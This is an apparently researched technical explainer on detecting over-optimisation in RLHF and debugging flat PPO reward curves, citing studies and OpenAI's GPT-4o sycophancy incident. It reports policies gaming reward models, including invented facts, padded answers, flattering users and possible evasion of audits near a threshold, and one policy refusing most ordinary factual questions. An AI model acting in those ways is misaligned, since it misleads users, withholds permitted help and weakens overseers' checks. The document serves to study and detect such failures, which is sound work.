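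Audits can also be used only to detect over-optimisation, with the gold scores kept out of the reward. Wang's policies generated 512 answers per step, so auditing 5 per cent gives about 26 answers per step and 1,280 over 50 steps. If the gap between proxy and gold scores has a standard deviation of 1 across answers, its average over those 50 steps has a standard error of about 0.03. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of about 0.7 in policies trained for 600 steps without audits, which would be easy to detect with a sample of this size.

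Scoring several answers to each prompt with both models can also indicate where quality is heading. In the simple model of learning described earlier, the gold reward rises in proportion to its covariance with the proxy reward among the answers to a prompt. Suppose that four answers have these scores:

| Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 3.1 |
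| Third | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Fourth | 4.6 | 2.8 |

The covariance is −0.02. The proxy scores still differ, so training can raise the reward curve, but mainly by favouring the worse answers. Near the peak of the gold reward, the average covariance would be close to zero.

The forecasting paper tested a related prediction on new runs. The researchers made controlled changes to a reward model and used the covariance to predict how each change would affect the gap between proxy and gold rewards. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts and fixed their forecasts before starting 54 training runs. Over the first 30 steps, the predicted and actual rankings of the changes had a correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed, though forecasts for genuine upgrades to the reward model kept their order. The covariance therefore needs to be remeasured often, and the experiment does not show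 that it can predict the exact peak of a run.

When the reward curve is flat, a clearly positive covariance means that the reward still favours better answers, even if noise or a small step size hides the progress. If the covariance is near zero, more training on the same reward is unlikely to improve quality much.

### A second reward model

Gold scores are expensive, so some teams use a second reward model that the policy never trains against. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one and scored its answers with the other.

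The scores from the two reward models rose together until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave a higher average score than the second one, which showed that the policy was exploiting something specific to the first model. The scores agreed for longer when the reward models were larger. Bai and colleagues used real human comparisons, but the second reward model was still only an estimate of human judgement.

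This method misses errors that the two models share. Suppose that over some period the policy's answers get worse by 0.2, but gain 1.0 from a bias in both reward models and another 0.5 from a bias in the first one only. The changes are then

first reward model: −0.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 = +1.3

second reward model: −0.2 + 1.0 = +0.8

The gap of 0.5 is a warning, but the second score has also risen while quality has fallen. Without the bias specific to the first model, there would be no gap. Splitting one dataset in half makes shared biases likely, because the same annotators judged the same kinds of answers. It also leaves each reward model with half the data.

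The second model can help explain a flat curve if it scores several answers to the same prompt. Where the two models' scores hardly correlate, most of the differences the policy is learning from are probably errors specific to one model. A strong correlation is less conclusive, because the scores would also correlate if both models rated long answers higher.

Wang and colleagues also used a second reward model, built on a different pretrained model, to choose which answers to audit. They audited an answer whenever the training reward model scored it far higher than the second model did. They set the threshold to select 5 per cent of the starting policy's answers. During training it selected 8.2 per cent because the two models' scores diverged further as the policy changed, and that increase is itself a warning of over-optimisation.

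These targeted audits reached a win rate of 73.1 per cent, the highest in the experiment apart from runs that used the gold reward throughout. There were also more of them than planned, and the gain per audit was about the same as for random audits. The policy may have begun to avoid audits, since answers just below the audit threshold were 3.7 per cent more common than a smooth distribution would predict. But the evidence is weak, because the interval for the difference from the random-audit runs, −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, includes zero.

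### Disagreement among several reward models

An ensemble, or group of reward models, extends the same idea. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

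The following example uses three reward models and subtracts half the variance in the last column.

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and correct | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Padded with repetition | 2.6, 0.8, 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Confident but invented | 1.8, 1.9, 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.80 |

The first reward model overrates the padded answer so much that its average score is higher than the careful answer's. The padded answer's scores have a variance of 0.86, compared with about 0.007 for each of the other answers, so both cautious methods rank it below the careful answer. None of the methods detects the invented answer because all three reward models overrate it by a similar amount.

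Comparing scores from different reward models requires a common reference point, because one model might score every answer 2 points higher than another while ranking them identically. Subtracting each model's average score over the same set of answers to the prompt removes this offset.

In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues found no over-optimisation with either cautious method, but the plain average over-optimised when they reversed a quarter of the training labels. With PPO and no KL penalty, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. These results show that disagreement contains useful information, but the team used it to change the reward and didn't test how reliably a rise in disagreement warns of a fall in quality.

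Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated over-optimisation, because some errors appeared in every member.

Reward models built on different developers' pretrained models can still make the same error. Wang's team used one built on Alibaba's Qwen and another built on Meta's Llama. Within each policy they tested, answers that accepted a user's wrong suggestion got about the same proxy score as answers that did not, although the accepting answers' gold reward was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Comparing the two models' scores would not reveal this error.

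The same two reward models did differ in how they scored invented facts. The Qwen-based model gave higher scores to confident details about things that do not exist, and policies trained against it invented such details in 97 to 100 per cent of tests. Policies trained against the Llama-based model did so in only 17 to 30 per cent, but they did not answer most ordinary factual questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead.

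Training on the lower of these two models' scores did not help. The resulting policies wrote much longer answers and won 61.4 per cent of comparisons with the starting policy, compared with 66.6 per cent after training on the Qwen-based model alone. This seems to conflict with Coste's results, but the experiments used different reward models and measures of quality, and Wang's team ran the combination only twice. An answer can also get high scores from both models by including features that each one overrates.

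An ensemble of reward models can make a reward curve flat. If the plotted reward is the average score minus half the variance, it stays the same when the average rises by 0.3 and the variance rises by 0.6. Plotting the average and the variance separately shows whether the policy has stopped changing or is moving towards answers the reward models disagree about.

### Signals from inside the models

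Some measurements need no new judgements during the run. The most common is KL distance, and Zheng's team also used answer length and perplexity. These show that the policy is changing, but not whether the change is good. A fixed KL limit also doesn't transfer well between runs. Huang's summarisation models had already failed at less than half the KL distance at which the gold reward in Wolf's first round fell below its starting level.

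*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looks for a more specific signal inside the reward model. Its reward model converts each answer into a short list of numbers, called a latent representation, and calculates the score from that list alone. The model is trained to predict human preferences, with a penalty for extra information about the answer in the representation, which is meant to discard details that do not affect people's preferences.

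When they compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning, the over-optimised ones usually lay far from the starting policy's answers in this representation. They turned this observation into an index by grouping the trained policy's answers into clusters and calculating

index = sum over clusters of (number of answers × distance from the cluster's centre to the nearest starting answer)

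For example, 100 answers in a cluster at distance 0.5 give an index of 50. If 10 of them move to a separate cluster at distance 8, the index rises to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 8 = 125. The index depends on the number of answers, so every measurement must use the same number.

In a run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outlying answers appeared, and stayed high. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that the method has some delay and requires generating answers to a test set. It also needs their special reward model, because outliers and over-optimisation were only weakly related inside ordinary ones, though this model can monitor a policy that is being trained against a different reward model.

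The same group later replaced the index with a statistical test in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025). The test uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an answer lies from the starting answers relative to their spread in each direction. Suppose the representation has two independent numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 among the starting answers. A shift of 0.5 in the first number gives a distance of 0.5, which is ordinary, but the same shift in the second gives a distance of 5, which would almost never happen by chance.

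If the starting answers follow a multidimensional bell curve, 1 per cent of them should fall beyond the threshold for a 1 per cent test. The detector measures the share of the trained policy's answers that fall beyond it. With 500 answers, about 5 should do so by chance, so 15 would be a strong sign of change. Real representations may not follow a bell curve, so it is safer to check the threshold on starting answers that were not used to set it.

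Miao's group tested this approach on four language models, with prompts from 15 datasets. This extends the evidence beyond the original experiment, but the 60 combinations of model and dataset are not independent training runs, because one trained policy can answer prompts from many datasets. The labels are also a weakness, because GPT-4 labelled answers as over-optimised using a list of familiar symptoms, such as repetition and excessive caution. The detector might therefore miss a new kind of failure, or mistake a good but unfamiliar style for a failure.

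Miao and colleagues also subtract this distance from the reward to discourage outlying answers. This may improve training, but it also trains the policy to keep the distance low, which makes the distance less reliable as an independent sign of over-optimisation. When the reward curve is flat, a rise in outliers shows that the policy has moved to unusual answers, but a low number of outliers doesn't show whether it has learned anything.

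In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the policy's hidden states, which are its internal representations. The reward model tended to give similar scores to answers with similar hidden states. Hidden states were less similar between a preferred and a rejected answer than between two preferred or two rejected answers, and this difference was larger in deeper layers.

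The researchers used hidden states to update the reward model during training, not to detect over-optimisation, so these correlations don't show that hidden states would work as a warning signal. The update method also can't correct every error, because it takes its labels from the reward model's own highest and lowest scores in each group. If the reward model ranks a bad answer first, the update reinforces the mistake.

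Huang and colleagues' work more directly helps explain a curve that flattens late in training. They found that answers to the same prompt became more alike as training continued, and that the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores. Very similar hidden states within a group of such answers would therefore be consistent with a policy that has little left to learn from.

### A failure that reached users

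Testing before release can also fail when the tests share a weakness with the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

According to OpenAI's May 2025 account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the offline evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

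The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI noted can favour agreeable answers. It also included changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several of these changes may have combined to increase sycophancy. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

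The account shows why the user test was a weak check on the new signal from user ratings. Both depended on whether people liked the answers, while the expert testers applied a different standard. But the account includes no reward curves, so it doesn't establish that the proxy reward kept rising as quality fell. Nor does it include an experiment that removed only the user ratings, which would be needed to tell how much of the sycophancy came from them.

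In Wang's experiments, neither reward model gave higher scores to answers that agreed with a user's mistake, and sycophancy did not grow during training. Wang and colleagues suspect that sycophancy would grow under a reward that favoured agreement. The GPT-4o case is consistent with that, but too many things changed at once for it to test the idea.

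## Tests that show why a reward curve is not rising

The following run and its results are invented, but the arithmetic applies to real runs. An engineer trains a small assistant with PPO on 200 prompts, in batches of 8, with one answer per prompt. The reward model was trained on 1,500 comparisons, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.05. After 300 steps, the raw score still changes by about half a point from one step to the next and has no visible trend.

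Seven tests can narrow down the cause. They come roughly in order of cost, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

| Test | What it needs here | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Score the first and latest policies on the same prompts | 1,600 new answers | Follows from sampling arithmetic |
| Read the KL distance, gradient size and clipping | The training log | Developers' advice, with no measured error rates |
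| Measure the spread of scores within prompts | 3,200 new answers | Predicted later gains for six reward models |
| Have a judge rank pairs of the policy's answers | 200 to 1,000 judgements | Partly tested |
| Judge the best of 16 answers | 200 judgements | Compared with PPO for four reward models |
| Train on a simple known reward | One or two short runs | Developers' advice |
| Repeat with other seeds | Several full runs | Several teams have measured the variation |

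### The same prompts before and after training

A rough version of the first test needs only the training log. With 200 prompts in batches of 8, a full pass takes 25 steps, and averaging the reward over a pass removes the noise from the choice of prompts. If scores for different answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference in average reward between the first and last passes has a standard error of 0.03.

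To reduce the noise, the engineer has the starting policy and the latest policy each write four answers to every prompt. The standard error of the change in score is then 0.015. In the invented run, the score rose by 0.02, so the true gain on these prompts is unlikely to be more than 0.05. A rise of 0.2 would have meant that the policy was improving but noise from small batches was hiding the gain.

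The trained and starting policies must answer under identical conditions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a self-published account of training runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a trained 14-billion-parameter model that beat its starting version by 16.7 points when it always chose the most probable token, but lost by 23.6 points when it was allowed to reason at length first.

A score can also be flat because the test was run too early. In Verma's runs, the reward lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, though he warns that this figure may not hold elsewhere. The test can't show why a score is flat, and a rise wouldn't show that quality had improved. If the score rises, the engineer should repeat the test on new prompts, because the model has already seen each training prompt 12 times.

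### Whether the policy has moved

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used open-source training program, explains which logged metrics to check. The program records the policy's KL distance from the reference model and the KL distance between successive versions of the policy. It also records the share of updates that PPO clips and the average ratio of new to old token probabilities, which should stay near 1.

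A KL distance from the reference model that stays near zero, with almost no clipping, suggests that the updates are tiny or the KL penalty is strong. walkinglabs' *B.4 Training Metrics Glossary*, part of an open course, also treats a long period near zero as a possible sign that the model isn't learning. But Zheng's team improved answers considerably at almost no KL distance, so scores on fixed prompts are needed to check whether the model is learning.

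In the invented run, the KL distance has reached 4 nats and PPO clips 20 per cent of updates, so the policy is moving. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a policy that moves 4 nats can gain at most 0.3 × √(2 × 4), or about 0.85, but this one gained only 0.02. Nearly all its movement was in directions that don't affect the score, which suggests that the updates are noisy or push the policy in the wrong direction.

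You can't tell those two causes apart by the size of the gradient, because noise makes the gradient larger. Comparing gradients from two different batches at the same saved policy is more informative. If the two gradients point in almost unrelated directions, noise dominates. A high share of clipped updates is also ambiguous. According to walkinglabs, it suggests either that the learning rate is too high or that the batches are too small and noisy.

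The recommended ranges for these measurements are only rough guides. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* advises keeping the KL distance between 0 and 10, but the invented run is well inside that range and learns nothing. A reading that stays below zero is a sign of a specific fault, because a true KL distance can't be negative. The FAQ attributes such readings to generation settings that change how the program picks tokens, such as a minimum answer length. A negative reading turns the KL penalty into a bonus, so the policy can raise its total reward by exploiting the setting while the raw score stays flat.

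*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) reports that a PPO policy first learned to write empty lines and random characters, while its KL distance and reward rose sharply. After the researchers normalised the reward, training was stable but slow, and the summaries did not improve on the measure they used. The paper attributes the slow progress to PPO's cautious updates. Without a test of the reward model on the policy's own answers, a weak reward signal could also explain it.

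### The spread of scores within a prompt

In the third test, the starting policy writes 16 answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them all. In the invented run, scores for answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.3, while the prompts' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.

Whether 0.3 is small depends on what it competes with. Against the KL penalty it is large. With a weight of 0.05, a gap of 0.3 allows the odds between two answers to change by a factor of e^6, or about 400, so the penalty isn't holding the policy back. But 0.3 is small compared with the differences between prompts. If PPO's critic predicts the same score for every prompt, the share of the variance in the advantages that comes from differences between answers is only

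0.3² / (0.3² + 1²) = 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8 per cent

The Hugging Face FAQ mentions this possibility among its debugging tips: the prompt, which the policy can't change, may dominate the reward.

A much smaller spread would make low reward variance the most likely reason the curve is not rising. Reading some of the answers can then show the cause of the low variance. If the 16 answers to a prompt are almost identical, the policy is producing too little variety. If they clearly differ in quality but get the same score, the reward model is failing to distinguish good answers from bad ones.

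The average spread can also hide differences between prompts. If it is 0.3, half the prompts could have a spread of 0.42 and the rest none, and the policy could still learn from the first half. Verma describes a similar run on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards. The training loss was zero on 70 per cent of steps, because all the answers in each group scored the same, but the model learned steadily from the remaining steps.

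The reward variance test has better support than most. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward variance closely tracked the later rise in proxy reward. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the rise in gold reward better than variance alone, with a correlation of 0.94. But those experiments used RLOO, which has no critic. With PPO, a poor critic can still hinder learning even when reward variance is reasonable.

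### Whether the reward model ranks the policy's answers correctly

Next, a trusted judge compares pairs of answers that the policy wrote to the same prompt, without seeing the reward model's scores. In the invented run, the reward model agrees with the judge on 110 of 200 pairs, or 55 per cent. The standard error is 3.5 points, so this is 1.4 standard errors above chance, and random guessing would do at least as well about 9 per cent of the time. With 16 answers to each prompt, the run can supply 1,000 separate pairs. If agreement is still 55 per cent on those, it is 3.2 standard errors above chance, and the reward model is weak but better than guessing.

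An unreliable judge makes the reward model look worse than it is. If the judge picks the better answer only 75 per cent of the time, independently of the reward model's mistakes, a reward model with a true accuracy of 60 per cent will agree with it on

0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.55

of pairs. Having two people judge some of the same pairs gives a rough idea of how much this matters.

The pairs must come from the policy because a reward model's accuracy varies a lot with their source. The smallest summarisation reward models that Huang and colleagues trained ranked 77 per cent of pairs correctly in one batch of human comparisons and 51 per cent in another.

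The test is also worth repeating on the latest policy's answers. If accuracy is much lower on these than on the starting policy's answers, the reward model may have gone out of date. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared ordinary PPO with a method that retrains the reward model during the run. The two performed alike for the first 100,000 samples, but after the first retraining the new method improved significantly while PPO stagnated. The result held across three seeds on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model.

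Low accuracy in the reward model suggests that any rise in reward will improve the answers only a little. It doesn't by itself explain the flat curve, because RM-Gemma-2B also had low accuracy and its curve rose steeply.

Accuracy is also better for detecting poor reward models than for choosing among decent ones. In the *RewardBench 2* experiments, benchmark scores roughly indicated PPO results at the low end, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies, unless the reward model was a poor match for the policy. The benchmark doesn't use the policy's own answers, so these results are only indirect evidence for this test.

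### The best of 16 answers

Best-of-n sampling tests a reward model without PPO. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) uses it to separate the quality of the reward model from the difficulties of optimising with PPO.

The engineer already has 16 scored answers to each prompt. Picking the best of 16 corresponds to a KL distance of 1.84 nats from the starting policy. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the expected gain in proxy reward is 1.77 × 0.3 = 0.53. PPO moved more than twice as far in KL and gained 0.02. The starting policy evidently writes some answers that this reward model scores well above the mean, but PPO has failed to make them more common, which makes a fault in the trainer more likely.

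The judge then compares each chosen answer with a random one from the same prompt. An accuracy of 55 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between score and quality if both follow bell curves. The chosen answers should therefore be better by 0.16 × 1.77, or about 0.28 standard deviations of quality, and win about 58 per cent of the comparisons. With 200 prompts, this win rate is 2.2 standard errors above an even split, so a test at the usual 5 per cent level would miss a gain of this size about 40 per cent of the time.

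Comparing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest is more sensitive, with an expected win rate of about 65 per cent, or 4.3 standard errors above chance. But a reward model that can only detect terrible answers would also pass, so this comparison can't replace the first one.

If the answers the reward model chooses are no better than random ones in a large enough sample, more PPO on the same reward model is unlikely to help. This inference is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it directly. The closest evidence is in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which evaluated four reward models with best-of-16 sampling and then used each to train a 13-billion-parameter model with PPO. The starting model averaged 56.8 across the paper's full set of benchmarks, while the best-of-16 gains come from a separate evaluation.

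| Reward model | Score on RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, one dataset | 61.0 | +5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | +7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, one dataset | 73.6 | +10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | +9.5 | 61.8 |

All four reward models passed the best-of-16 test, and PPO improved the policy with all of them. But the size of the best-of-16 gain hardly predicted the size of the PPO gain. The correlation is about 0.4, which means little with four points. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score led to the lowest average after PPO. Best-of-16 may therefore be useful as a pass-or-fail check, but no reward model in this experiment failed it, so we don't know how PPO would have done with one that did.

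Passing is no guarantee either, because a reward model with tiny score gaps can also pass. The spread test covers that weakness.

### A reward with a known answer

To test the trainer, the engineer replaces the reward model with a simple formula and changes nothing else. For example, the reward might be highest for answers of 60 tokens and fall as answers get longer or shorter. Singhal et al. showed that PPO can learn such a reward. The engineer should scale it so that answers to one prompt still differ by about 0.3, or the test will be easier than the real task.

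If the average length doesn't move towards 60, the fault is probably in the trainer: the learning rate, the critic, the handling of unfinished answers or a bug. The engineer should first check that the starting policy sometimes writes answers close to that length, because PPO can't reinforce answers it never samples.

Developers of training software recommend similar checks. Hugging Face advises starting from a working example, changing one thing at a time and beginning with a single reward signal. *LLM Probe Environments*, from the makers of the AgileRL reinforcement learning library, provides a series of small tasks that get harder. In the first, the model must always answer with the same digit. In the second, the right digit depends on the prompt. Later tasks add arithmetic and movement over several turns. A trainer that passes the first task but fails the second can reinforce an answer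 but can't make it depend on the prompt. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning* presents such tasks as a way to locate errors, but gives no figures on how often they find one.

Hugging Face's manual also includes a command that runs PPO with a dummy reward model, but this confirms only that the program runs. A stricter check is to repeat the manual's reference run, which uses published summarisation models from Huang's team. In that run, a GPT-4o mini judge preferred the PPO model's summaries 64.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.0 per cent for the starting model. If an installation can't come close to this result, it has a problem unrelated to the engineer's own data. The reference run generated a million answers, over 400 times as many as the 2,400 in the invented run. The invented run might therefore be too short, but that alone wouldn't explain why the model moved 4 nats from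 its starting point for a reward gain of only 0.02.

In the invented run, training on the length reward shortens the average answer from 110 tokens to 70, as intended. This shows only that the trainer works in an easy case. The length reward applies the same formula to every prompt, so the critic has almost nothing to learn, whereas the real reward differs greatly between prompts.

A harder version of the test imitates differences in reward between prompts. The engineer adds a fixed random bonus for each prompt, with a standard deviation of 1, to the length reward. The bonus doesn't depend on the answer, so the best policy is unchanged. If the average length now stays at about 105 tokens, the critic is failing to remove the differences between prompts, and the resulting noise is overwhelming the updates. The published advice doesn't include this version, and no study appears to have tried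 it.

With little extra computation, the engineer can correct this by averaging the scores of each prompt's 16 answers from the spread test and subtracting that average from every later score on the prompt. The average estimates the prompt's typical score with a standard error of 0.3/√16 = 0.075. After the subtraction, differences between answers account for about 94 per cent of the variance in the advantages, up from 8 per cent, even if the critic learns nothing. The plotted curve is also easier to read, because the standard error of a batch average falls from 0.36 to 0.11. Hugging Face suggests a simpler version, which subtracts the score that the reward model gives to the prompt alone.

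With this change the curve should start to rise, but the reward model is still right on only 55 per cent of pairs. A rise of one standard deviation in score, or 0.3 points, would improve quality by only 0.16 standard deviations on average. The engineer also needs more comparisons. Gao's reward models did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000, and the engineer has 1,500.

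### Other seeds

The last test is to repeat a stalled run with different random seeds, because a single stall may be bad luck. If four runs out of four stall, the cause is probably systematic, although the 95 per cent confidence interval for the stall rate extends down to 40 per cent. If two stall and two improve, the settings are close to the boundary between learning and stalling, and comparing one run before a repair with one run after it would give very little evidence of whether the repair worked.

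The engineer can change the seed for PPO alone, which alters the order of the prompts and the sampled answers, or also retrain the reward model with a new seed, which alters the scores too. Among Huang's smallest reward models, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across four seeds, but the average score on the validation answers had a standard deviation of 0.94. Raw scores from different reward models are therefore not comparable, so the same judge should compare all the final policies.

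Verma gives a formula for the number of runs that each of two settings needs:

runs per setting = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference between the settings and σ is the standard deviation of the results across seeds. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level. With σ at 5 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per setting, and detecting a difference of 2 points takes 99. Verma stresses that σ must come from independent runs. The jumps within one reward curve do not measure the variation between seeds.

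Other teams report much less variation. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.5 or less for a 32-billion-parameter one. *SD-Search* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.8 points across five seeds for a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching, but called five seeds a modest sample. If σ is 1 point, the formula gives only about four runs to detect a 2-point difference.

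Those small figures are uncertain, because a standard deviation of 1 point estimated from three seeds has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.5 to 6.3 points, which doesn't rule out Verma's 5 points. These experiments also scored answers against known solutions or tests, and training against a weak learned reward model may vary more, as Huang's two failures in four runs suggest.

Testing one trained model on more questions can't replace extra training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings but different seeds, and found that the variation between runs was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. Combining the two gives a total uncertainty about 2.2 times that error bar.

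Far fewer runs are enough to detect a large effect. In the invented case, the engineer trains three policies with the original settings and three with the repaired ones, and the judge rates all three repaired policies above all three originals. If the repair made no difference, this result would occur by chance 1 time in 20. With four runs of each, it would occur 1 time in 70.
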